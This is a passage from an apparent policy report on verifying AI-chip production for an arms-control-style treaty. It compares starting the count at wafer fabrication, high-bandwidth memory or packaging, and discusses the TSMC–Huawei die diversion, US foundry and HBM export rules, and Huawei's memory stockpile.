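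A drafter could instead start accounting once packaging has joined the die to its memory. The packaged chip is normally the first object that can compute, and inspectors can check its performance, transistors and HBM directly. Starting here also fits the IAEA's instruction to concentrate on the material closest to a weapon. But the comparison with uranium is looser at this point, because uranium at the 34(c) point still has to go through at least one more major plant before anyone can use it in a bomb, while a packaged accelerator needs only a circuit board, a host computer, power and cooling.

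The latest candidate starting point in the supply chain is a working server, the first product that a customer can plug in and use. Nobody could dispute that the item was finished. But server assembly is probably the easiest step for a determined buyer to copy, and NVIDIA sells single modules as well as complete racks. If accounting began with servers, modules that went to an unlisted assembler would never be counted.

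The tested die is therefore the closest literal match, and the server seems the poorest. Choosing between the die and the package is harder because it depends on whether someone could package dies in secret. The uranium rule relied on inspectors knowing about every conversion plant, and starting at the package would rely on their knowing about every plant that could do advanced packaging. HBM doesn't fit this comparison because it arrives from separate factories as a finished component. If the parties want to count it, they have to list it separately, with its own starting point.

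### Five tests for a starting point

The comparison with uranium can't settle the matter, so it helps to judge each stage by the same five questions:

1. How much of what passes through this stage is AI hardware?
2. How few sites handle it?
3. Can inspectors identify each unit individually?
4. How much work remains before a diverted item is usable?
5. How much unrelated business would inspectors see?

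The number of sites matters because each one needs visits, records and probably cameras. The count should include plants that could handle the item, not only those that do so today. TSMC performs nearly all CoWoS packaging, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's initial list of approved packaging and testing companies includes about two dozen firms. Most may never package a leading accelerator, but an inspector would want to know which ones had the equipment to do it.

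A starting point is better the more work an item still needs before anyone can use it. Inspectors then have longer to find a recorded item that is stolen, and an item taken before it is recorded is at least further from use. The equipment and materials this work requires matter as well as the time it takes. Epoch AI's figures give about ten weeks from a completed wafer to shipment and about eight from the start of packaging, a difference of only two weeks. But a thief who takes bare dies also needs an advanced packaging line and a supply of HBM, neither of which is needed for finished packages.

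Inspecting a foundry could expose confidential information about business unrelated to AI chips. Its production records could reveal how many phone processors Apple has ordered, or that a rival is about to launch a new product. Inspectors may be able to avoid some of this exposure by looking only at particular product lines, but then they have to trust the foundry about what is on the other lines. Even a plant that handles only accelerators has several competing customers who don't want each other to see their orders.

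These tests will often conflict. An early starting point leaves a thief with more work, but may require inspectors to check many more products that have nothing to do with AI.

### How much of each stage is AI hardware

Epoch AI, which has the best public figures on the first test, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of the world's output of logic made on 3–5 nm processes, the most advanced then in use for accelerators.

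To get these percentages, Epoch AI first estimates the total supply. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $4.87 billion from 3 nm wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is 244,000 wafers. Allowing for TSMC's 90% share, world output was about 271,000. For CoWoS, Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year. For HBM, it relies mostly on memory companies' statements about sales and the size of the market, which Micron put at $35 billion for 2025.

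Epoch AI then estimates how much the four designers used by working backwards from the number of chips they sold, allowing for components lost in production. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies, 70% pass their test and 95% of those survive packaging. If each accelerator needs one die, a wafer yields about 40 accelerators, so 40,000 accelerators would require about 1,000 wafers. Epoch AI also adds chips that NVIDIA and AMD had made but not yet sold, and adjusts the dates for production lags.

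Most of these inputs are uncertain because companies don't publish yields or wafer prices, and they report revenue for whole divisions instead of individual chips. Epoch AI therefore runs the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values and reports a middle estimate with a 90% interval. It has more confidence in the annual figures than in the quarterly ones.

Epoch AI's own publications differ slightly. The methodology for its quarterly dataset puts the AI share in 2025 at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic, while the dataset's announcement gives about 11% for logic. Other analysts get similar results. TrendForce's estimates for the four designers add up to 95% of HBM by value. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's 3 nm shipments 4 to 12% below Epoch AI's figures in each quarter of 2025, which would raise the AI share of logic a little. Disagreements of this size matter for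 a production forecast but hardly affect the choice of a starting point, because most HBM and CoWoS capacity goes into AI chips, while most advanced logic goes into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products.

Some of the remainder is related to AI, however. Epoch AI doesn't track Huawei, Cambricon, Meta, Microsoft and several other designers, so it counts their chips as "Other", along with unused capacity and estimation errors. In the last quarter of 2024, "Other" accounted for more than a third of the HBM supply. Epoch AI attributes a good part of that to Chinese companies stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect.

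The percentages also differ somewhat from what an inspector would count. HBM's share is by value, and newer memory costs more per gigabyte, so the share by number of stacks could be different. The packaging figure covers only TSMC's CoWoS lines. A plant that mostly packages phone chips, with one line for accelerators, would do much worse on the first test.

The shares can also change quickly. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. Their share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 84% in the fourth, as TSMC expanded that capacity. Epoch AI expects AI to take more of the advanced logic supply as designs such as NVIDIA's Rubin move to 3 nm. Negotiators who choose a starting point from 2025 figures should check the shares again before the agreement takes effect.

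### When a unit gets a readable identity

Individual identification, the third test, depends on how factories number their products. Foundries process wafers in lots, usually of up to 25, and a laser writes a code on each wafer. Factory records identify a die by its lot, its wafer and its position on that wafer. This works until a saw separates the dies, because they all look the same.

Many chipmakers burn an electronic identifier into tiny fuses on the die, typically during testing. The identifier often contains the die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer, which link a loose die to the foundry's records. But it can only be read by connecting the die to test equipment, so an inspector can't read it by looking at a tray of dies in a storeroom. The industry standard for HBM similarly provides for a serial number that test equipment can read from the stack.

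After packaging, the chip has a surface large enough to mark. The packager usually prints or engraves a part number and a date or lot code, and sometimes adds a machine-readable code for the individual unit. A drafter needs to know whether the markings identify the unit or only its lot, because hundreds of packages can share a lot code. The circuit board then gets its own serial number on a label. On many data-centre products, NVIDIA's management software can report that number and a separate identifier for the GPU that doesn't appear on any label.

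The identifiers that are easiest to read are also the easiest to fake. Anyone can move a label between boards, but changing fuses inside a die is much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware governance should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, rather than impossible. For chip accounts, this could mean scanning every label and checking a random sample against the electronic identifiers.

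This check works only if manufacturers keep records of which dies and memory stacks went into each package, and which packages went onto each board. An agreement should require these records wherever its accounting begins. Suppose accounting starts at packaging, but the foundry still has to keep a list of the dies it made. If an inspector reads a die's identifier inside a finished accelerator and can't find it on the list, the foundry has either made a mistake or produced dies it didn't declare.

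## Starting at wafer fabrication

The foundry is the earliest point where anyone could keep a complete list of AI dies. If accounting began there, every later site would work from the foundry's figures, and a packager that received 40,000 dies would have to account for all of them. A foundry can count its wafers almost perfectly, but it is less sure how many good dies they contain and often relies on its customer to say what the dies are for.

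### What the foundry's ledger would contain

The table follows a batch of 1,000 wafers with the same accelerator design. The numbers are invented, but the 70% pass rate is within Epoch AI's range for advanced processes.

| Entry | Quantity | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 | Purchases of blank wafers |
| Wafers broken or scrapped | 20 | The scrapped wafers |
| Wafers finished | 980 | The laser code on each wafer |
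| Dies on those wafers, at 60 each | 58,800 | The layout of the design |
| Dies that pass the test | 41,160 | Test records |
| Dies that fail | 17,640 | Test records and the failed dies |
| Good dies shipped to the packager | 40,000 | The packager's receipts |
| Good dies still in stock | 1,160 | A count |

The wafer entries are the most reliable. A foundry's computers track each wafer through hundreds of steps, because losing one can cost thousands of dollars. Inspectors would still have to account for unfinished wafers. A line that starts 1,000 wafers a week and takes 14 weeks to finish them has about 14,000 in progress, and nobody would want to stop production to count them. But wafers travel in closed carriers of up to 25, so inspectors could open a sample of the 560 or so carriers and compare the contents with the computer's record.

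The ledger would need a separate account for each design. Foundries print circuits from photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced design needs dozens of them, and a foundry can't make the design without the right set. Inspectors could therefore check the list of designs against a list of mask sets, without opening anybody's design files.

### Why the number of good dies is uncertain

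Most of the uncertainty comes from yield, the share of dies that pass. Tiny defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a large die is more likely to catch one. The simplest textbook model is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. An accelerator die of 8 cm² on a process with 0.05 defects per cm² has a yield of e^(−0.4), or 67%. If the defect rate rises to 0.06, the yield falls to 62%. The same rise would lower the yield of a 1 cm² phone processor from 95% to 94%.

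A five-point fall in accelerator yield can therefore have an innocent cause, so a foundry could falsely report one to hide chips. Suppose the foundry in the table reported a yield of 65% instead of the true 70%. It could declare 38,220 good dies and hide the other 2,940 while still reporting the correct wafer count. The hidden dies from this single batch would be enough for 1,470 B200 accelerators.

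Whether a die counts as "good" is also partly a commercial decision. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, but NVIDIA sells its main version with 132 switched on, so a die with a few faulty units can still pass. A die with only 120 working units fails NVIDIA's test for that product, but it could still be very useful to a buyer who can't legally get an H100, if they could package it and get it running.

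The foundry may not test the wafers itself, since specialist firms also do this work. Foundries often ship whole wafers to a packager with an electronic map showing which dies passed. The packager saws the wafer, picks out the good dies and leaves the failed ones. The rejects therefore leave the foundry on the same wafers as the good dies, and a rule that required only the foundry to account for scrap would miss them.

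To check the count properly, an inspector would need the wafer maps, the raw test results, the customer's criteria for passing and, most importantly, the rejects themselves. If the dishonest foundry had already removed its 2,940 good dies, the scrap pile would be 2,940 short of the 20,580 rejects in the foundry's books. If it had left them in the pile to collect later, one reject in seven would work, and an inspector who retested 20 rejects at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one good die.

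This is cheap for an inspection, but it only works if someone is required to keep the rejects until an inspector has seen them. Retesting also needs the customer's test program and equipment made to fit that particular die. An inspector could also check the yields of other products on the same line, since a real rise in defects should affect the phone chips too. Foundries would probably resist disclosing these yields, because they reveal costs and are among the figures foundries least want competitors to see.

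For these reasons, it would be better to make the first entry when a wafer starts or finishes fabrication than when a die passes its test. The accounts would then begin with a count that nobody can plausibly dispute, and failed dies would appear as a declared loss that inspectors can question. If the accounts began with good dies, the foundry would decide how many items there were before the accounting began.

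### Few foundries, but mostly other customers' chips

The best argument for starting with wafer fabrication is that there are few plants to visit. TSMC dominates advanced production, and Jason Grebe of Intel told a congressional hearing that more than 90% of advanced logic production is in Taiwan, according to S&P Global (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the same fact when it made foundries responsible for reporting on their customers. Only a few foundries can make restricted chips, and they can help check the many more designers and packagers they work with.

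A thief who takes bare dies still needs memory and a packaging line. Wafer fabrication is the first step in making the logic die, so if accounting starts there, any later diversion of a declared die falls within the accounts.

The problem with starting at wafer fabrication is that roughly nine in ten of the foundry's advanced wafers would have nothing to do with the agreement. Inspectors could concentrate on large dies, but several small dies can be combined into one large accelerator, so inspectors would also need at least a basic record of the wafers made for phone and computer companies.

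A foundry could protect some of those companies' secrets by replacing customers' names with codes. Inspectors would see that customer 17 ordered 5,000 wafers of design 203, with dies of a certain size, but not who customer 17 was. They could still check that the numbers added up, but they wouldn't see the customer's name, which was the most important entry in the largest known diversion of AI dies.

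### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei designs AI accelerators under the name Ascend. US rules have barred TSMC from making them since 2020. But according to a letter from the US House Select Committee on China (2026), Huawei obtained millions of Ascend logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo.

Sophgo ordered the wafers as though the chips were its own product. TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of them, according to a SemiAnalysis figure the committee cites, and the dies ended up with Huawei. The committee calls Sophgo a front company, but Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

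In October 2024 researchers at TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that TSMC had manufactured a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. No regulator or auditor had found the dies by checking records. The House Select Committee on China says TSMC also made a key computing die in the 910B's successor, the 910C. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In August 2026 it still faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

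Nobody has published a count of the dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimates that there are over 2 million, while SemiAnalysis estimates 2.9 million. The 910C uses two dies, so a difference of as many as 900,000 would be enough for 450,000 more accelerators, before any losses in packaging.

Uncertainty about yield could by itself produce a gap of that size. Suppose each wafer cost $10,000 and had room for 80 of these large dies. Then $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies. A yield of 50% gives 2 million good dies, and a yield of 73% gives 2.9 million. Both yields are plausible, though the estimates weren't necessarily reached this way. TSMC's records should show how many wafers it shipped, but they may not show how many working dies Huawei received.

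### What a foundry ledger would have shown

TSMC's books could have balanced throughout. It started the wafers openly, finished them, billed for them and shipped them to the customer that had ordered them. An inspector who compared wafer starts with shipments would have found nothing missing, because the false statement was about whose chips they were, which a stock count can't test.

A ledger would still have shown Sophgo, a little-known designer, buying half a billion dollars' worth of very large dies, which is a good reason to ask where they were going. If the accounting had continued past the foundry, the next owner would have had to show either the dies or a record of passing them on. Sophgo would have needed a declared packager with matching receipts. Without one, inspectors would have had a shortfall of perhaps 2 million dies to investigate, probably well before anyone took apart an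 Ascend chip.

The foundry's list would also have made the eventual discovery more useful. TechInsights could tell that TSMC had made the die. If the die had carried an electronic identifier, an inspector with TSMC's records could have traced it to a particular wafer, order and shipping date, and then looked for the rest of that order.

Export controls depend on who the buyer is, so a false name can defeat them entirely. An agreement that counted all chips, including China's, would still record the dies, whether they belonged to Sophgo or Huawei. The total number of dies in China would be right as long as the foundry reported every shipment. A false name would still matter if the two companies had separate limits, or if the dies then went somewhere undeclared.

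### Die banks

Huawei could stockpile its finished logic dies and package them later. The industry calls this kind of stockpile a die bank, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep one. A wafer takes months to make, so a designer with dies in storage can respond much faster to a new order. With its die bank, Huawei could keep building accelerators after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, as long as it could also find enough memory.

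Die banks are small and easy to hide. At 40 good dies per wafer, 2 million dies take up 50,000 wafers, which fill 2,000 shipping boxes of 25 and would fit into two or three large shipping containers. Die banks need clean, dry storage but very little electricity and no cooling plant, so the kinds of evidence that might reveal a secret data centre would not reveal them.

An agreement that starts at the foundry would cover new die banks automatically, because each die would already be recorded when it went into storage. One that starts at packaging would miss them until the dies reached a declared plant. For dies made before the agreement took effect, the parties would have to declare an opening inventory, and inspectors would have to compare it with old foundry records of wafers shipped. TSMC's sales to Sophgo show why those records should go back several years and include customers that seemed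 unimportant at the time.

### The American foundry due diligence rule

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the Sophgo case by publishing what the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule. It is the closest thing in law to a control that starts at the foundry. Although the rule is an export control rather than a system of accounts, a treaty drafter could borrow several of its parts.

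The agency worried that customers might lie about a chip's performance, or order a die just below the government's warning level and then pay another company to combine several of them in one package. It wanted criteria that companies could verify. A foundry knows immediately which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager.

The rule presumes that a chip is a restricted data-centre chip if it is a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or if it has non-planar transistors, a newer three-dimensional type. The presumption applies whenever a foundry or an OSAT (an outside packaging and testing company) wants to export such a chip to any country. Unless the exporter can overcome the presumption, the chip needs whatever licence a restricted AI chip would need.

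There are three ways to overcome it:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized". The foundry may then rely on the designer's statement about the chip's performance.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

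The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and MediaTek. Government agencies looked at each company's export record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. An authorized designer qualifies without this approval if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information that the foundry passes to the government.

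This status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to be authorized, and would have kept the status for only 180 days after applying. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December.

The second and third routes depend on the transistor count of the whole package. The limit is higher for chips without HBM, and rises over time:

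| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher figure in the agency's explanation |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The increases presumably make room for ordinary processors, which gain transistors with each generation. The agency's explanation gives a limit of 35 billion for exports completed "in 2027" and 40 billion for "2029 or thereafter", which seems to return the limit to 30 billion for 2028. This may well be a drafting error, and drafters of a treaty with a schedule of thresholds could easily repeat it.

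The count covers the whole package, so splitting a chip into smaller dies doesn't lower it. Two dies with 16 billion transistors each count as 32 billion, which is why the rule accepts an attestation only from the company that packages them. The first approved OSATs included Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself.

Sophgo's order would have failed all of these tests. As a Chinese company, it could be neither approved nor authorized. A die of about 650 mm², on a process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, has an approximate transistor count of 58.5 billion, almost twice the limit. TSMC would have needed a licence even if it had believed everything Sophgo told it. A front company based in an allied country, with its owners hidden, would have had a better chance because it could claim to be an authorized designer.

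The reporting requirement is meant to address that risk. Each quarter, a foundry must report on the restricted chips it makes for authorized designers, giving the designer's name and address, the products and the quantity sold. It must also submit a vetting form covering, for example, whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination. The first report, due on 31 May 2025, covered 31 January to 30 April, so the government might not learn of a sale until four months after it happened.

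These reports contain much less information than a ledger would. They don't include wafers started, yields or rejected dies. They also leave out chips from the approved designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon). That makes sense for catching front companies, since the government already trusts those designers not to lie about their chips. But an accounting body that received only these reports would have no record of most of the world's AI dies.

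### Objections to the rule

Almost any kind of chip can be made on a 16-nanometre process, and the industry's main complaint is that the rule catches too much. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by a former TSMC lawyer and a trade specialist, points out that the government could refuse to allow the export of a chip that performs well below the threshold because no company the government accepts can vouch for it. A small designer with a legitimate product may lose its foundry because it chose a packager the government doesn't accept. The paper also cites reports that TSMC had already stopped shipping some orders to packaging plants in China, even those belonging to approved OSATs.

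They also object that most of the work falls on foundries, which have to collect information from designers, check it and report it. The government answers that few other companies could do this, and that most foundry revenue comes from places where designers can qualify without a licence. It expected about 375 extra licence applications a year. That seems modest for the whole industry, though it doesn't reflect the cost to foundries of vetting customers that turn out to need no licence.

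The government's capacity is a more serious worry. CSIS doubted in the same article that the agency could enforce such detailed rules. The delay in the deadline for designers gives some support to this, because the agency said it needed more time to process applications. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include the major chip designers and manufacturers, has backed a $215 million increase in the agency's budget, S&P Global reports. Before the rules took effect, a treaty body would need staff who could judge customers and designs as well as count wafers.

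### The rule in late 2026

For more than a year it was unclear whether the rule fully applied. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce that regulation. Foundries seem to have followed the due diligence rule anyway. But in August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that a foundry could read the announcement as permission to send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. He asked the agency to confirm that the checks were still required.

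The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the foundry presumption but removed some of the ways to overcome it.

The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that transistor counts attested by a foundry or an OSAT no longer help if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, Russia or another country in the American risk groups. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers in these five countries can still use the first route, by becoming approved, but Chinese companies can't. The aim is to stop Chinese-backed firms in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into dies small enough to pass and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese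 foundries.

TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says the company halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence. It would generally offer those customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Previously, TSMC could accept an order after checking that the design's technical characteristics put the chip outside the controls. It would now also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes.

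As a result, the harm to ordinary products has grown. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the new controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. The rule may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The government moved away from technical checks and towards judging the designer, evidently because it did not trust a transistor count to catch every disguised AI chip, even when a foundry or an approved packager had vouched for the count. A treaty that included China could hardly copy this solution, because it would have to apply the same rules to Chinese and American designers. It could instead keep the presumption and let inspectors verify the count themselves.

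### What would still escape

The gap left by rejected dies is the simplest to close. An agreement can require whoever saws the wafer to keep them, let inspectors retest a sample, and then destroy the rest on camera.

Misdescribed designs are harder to deal with. A customer could present an accelerator die as a network chip, or divide the accelerator into eight small dies that each look harmless. Inspectors at the foundry would then count the dies correctly but misclassify them. They could catch this by following a sample of every large order to the packager, including orders supposedly unrelated to AI, and checking what the finished package contains. They can use the foundry's books to choose which orders to follow, but they would still need to visit the packager.

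A foundry outside the agreement would not keep a ledger for inspectors, and its dies could go straight to a packager that inspectors also didn't know about. Inspectors might learn about the foundry only when one of its dies turned up in an accelerator and matched no declared wafer. To find such a die, they would have to buy suspicious accelerators and take them apart, as TechInsights did with the Ascend.

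## Starting at high-bandwidth memory

An agreement could start its accounting with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most leading accelerators use. A logic die missing from the foundry's records would still need memory to work as an accelerator. Few companies make HBM, and about nine-tenths of the supply goes into AI chips, so inspectors would see far less unrelated business than at a foundry. However, an HBM stack can't compute anything, and some accelerators don't use HBM.

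### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that the DRAM in a normal computer sits on separate chips, and data travels to the processor through fairly narrow channels on the motherboard. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias link the layers of an HBM stack.

To make these connections, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with copper. It then grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and etches it a final time to uncover the ends of the copper. After cutting the dies apart, it stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and joins the layers with microscopic bumps of solder.

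Stacking is difficult even for experienced companies. The SemiAnalysis article *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) lists cracked dies, warping and faulty bonds among the usual problems. Taller stacks have more places to fail. If each layer had a 98% chance of bonding correctly, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 78% of twelve-layer ones.

Accelerators need HBM because they can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) over and over. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell accelerator with HBM, can read 8 terabytes per second, so it can read all the weights 80 times a second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory, reads 1.6 terabytes per second, so it could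 read them only 16 times a second, however fast its processor was.

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators carry eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each. The number varies more across Huawei's designs. Epoch AI's figures for memory capacity imply four stacks of 16 gigabytes on the Ascend 910B and eight on the 910C, while the newer 950DT has room for four larger stacks.

### Three makers and a newcomer

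SK hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so these three companies earned nearly all HBM revenue.

The most likely fourth maker is CXMT, a Chinese company that already ranks fourth in ordinary DRAM. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue. Reuters' sources said in late October that CXMT had sent samples to Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months. By then, Samsung was selling the next generation, HBM4. *China's memory giants have a record year*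 (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets its specifications, Reuters' sources said, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Wang and colleagues get a similar figure for CXMT's older HBM3. They estimate that about 35% of the dies pass their test and 70% of the stacks made from good dies work, for an overall yield of about 25%.

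A memory plant, like a foundry, could hide output by understating its yield. If it started enough wafers for a million stacks and reported a 25% yield when the true yield was 30%, it could hide 50,000 stacks, enough for 6,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. Inspectors would also have to track two kinds of rejects, dies and finished stacks.

Inspectors in China would also have to visit more than the memory makers' own factories. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron do their own stacking, but CXMT works with outside packaging companies such as Tongfu Microelectronics. DRAM dies may therefore leave one company's factory and become HBM at another's. Downing reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Inspectors couldn't rely on a list of HBM plants until they knew where that memory came from.

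Ordinary memory plants matter too, because their owners can convert them to make HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, but to use only about 30,000 of them for HBM. If CXMT secretly moved a tenth of the rest to HBM, it would roughly double its HBM output. It would need extra equipment to make and fill HBM's vertical connections, so a treaty could require memory companies to declare those machines and let inspectors look for them in plants that supposedly make only ordinary DRAM.

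### Checking accelerators against stacks

An HBM ledger is useful mainly because an inspector can use it to calculate the maximum number of accelerators a packager could have made. The inspector needs only the number of stacks the packager used and the number in each accelerator.

The table shows the check for a packaging plant that makes only B300s. The quantities are invented, and the stock figures include stacks in half-finished packages.

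| Entry for the quarter | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 60,000 |
| Received from memory makers | 1,000,000 |
| In stock at the end | 40,000 |
| Used during the quarter | 1,020,000 |
| In 120,000 finished B300s | 960,000 |
| In 3,700 failed packages | 29,600 |
| Unexplained | 30,400 |

The plant can't have made more than 127,500 B300s from 1,020,000 stacks, because each B300 uses eight. It has declared 120,000 and can show the inspector 3,700 failed units. That leaves 30,400 stacks, enough for another 3,800 accelerators, and the inspector should ask what happened to them. They may be in unrecorded scrap or in accelerators that left the plant undeclared.

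This check requires no knowledge of how a B300 works, and nobody has to reveal a foundry's yields. The memory company is also a separate business from the packager, often in another country, so the packager would need its help to falsify both companies' shipping records.

However, the check limits the number of accelerators rather than their computing power, and designers can change how much computing power they build around each stack. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, and that the ratio will reach about 9 in 2028. A treaty that capped a country's stacks would therefore allow more computing power as designs improved. The ledger should record each stack's capacity and generation, but inspectors would still need to know which accelerator it went into.

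The limit also works only while memory is scarce. Another SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that China's largest foundry, SMIC, could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would ship only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked HBM. During such a shortage, a count of stacks gives a good estimate of accelerator production, but it would give a poor one if a country had ten million spare stacks in a warehouse.

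### The American control on HBM

The United States began controlling HBM in December 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters now need a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the agency said every stack then in production exceeded that threshold.

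The agency also created an exception for companies that package chips in China or elsewhere for legitimate customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, in a version dated February 2025, sets the conditions. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries and no Chinese parent company. It must send the memory stacks directly to the packaging site, never to a distributor, and their bandwidth must be below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

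If the packager isn't from the United States or an approved country, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the HBM stacks inside them and compares the number with what it sent. A difference of more than 1% is a "red flag". The exporter can't release the chips or send more HBM to the same designer or packager until it can explain the difference. If it can't, it must report the difference to the government within 60 days of discovering it.

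This procedure is a small working example of accounting for AI hardware. It compares what entered a plant with what came out and stops trade when the difference exceeds a set tolerance. A treaty could use the same procedure, though a 1% tolerance may be too generous for large plants. A packager handling a million stacks could lose 10,000 without exceeding it, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. A drafter could cap the tolerance at a fixed number, for example by allowing a loss of 1% or 1,000 stacks, whichever is smaller.

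Once HBM is packaged with a processor, it no longer counts as memory under the rule, and only the performance limits for processors apply to the finished chip. If the processor is slow enough, the package can go to China even though the same memory couldn't go there by itself. Exporters therefore don't need a memory licence for every network chip that contains HBM, but the rule depends on the memory staying in the package.

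### Huawei's stockpile

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks before the control took effect, with Samsung as the main supplier. According to SemiAnalysis's September article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks that China obtained, and the rest came through other suppliers and routes.

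The earlier article assigns all 13 million stacks to Huawei, while the later one gives this as the total for China. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which would be 10.4 million.

SemiAnalysis estimates that 7 million Samsung stacks went to China between 2 December, when the control was announced, and the compliance deadline on 31 December. That was enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, before packaging losses. Press reports had also warned buyers for months that a control was coming.

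An agreement with a public start date would create the same incentive, and large countries cannot negotiate a treaty in secret for long. Drafters could reduce the problem by making the opening inventory cover all HBM shipped since a date before the talks became public. Memory companies have records of those sales, so inspectors could ask each buyer to show the stacks or the accelerators that contain them.

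Epoch AI's attempt to work out how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026 resembles what such an inspector would do:

1. Huawei received 10.4 million stacks.
2. It used them in about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or 6.1 million stacks in working chips.
3. About one package in five failed, so it used 7.6 million stacks altogether.
4. That left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

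Every figure in this calculation is an estimate, including the original 13 million stacks. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. An inspector with Samsung's sales records and access to Huawei's packagers could replace most of these estimates with counts. The inspector could also check the result against the millions of logic dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC, since each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks.

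### Memory that left inside other products

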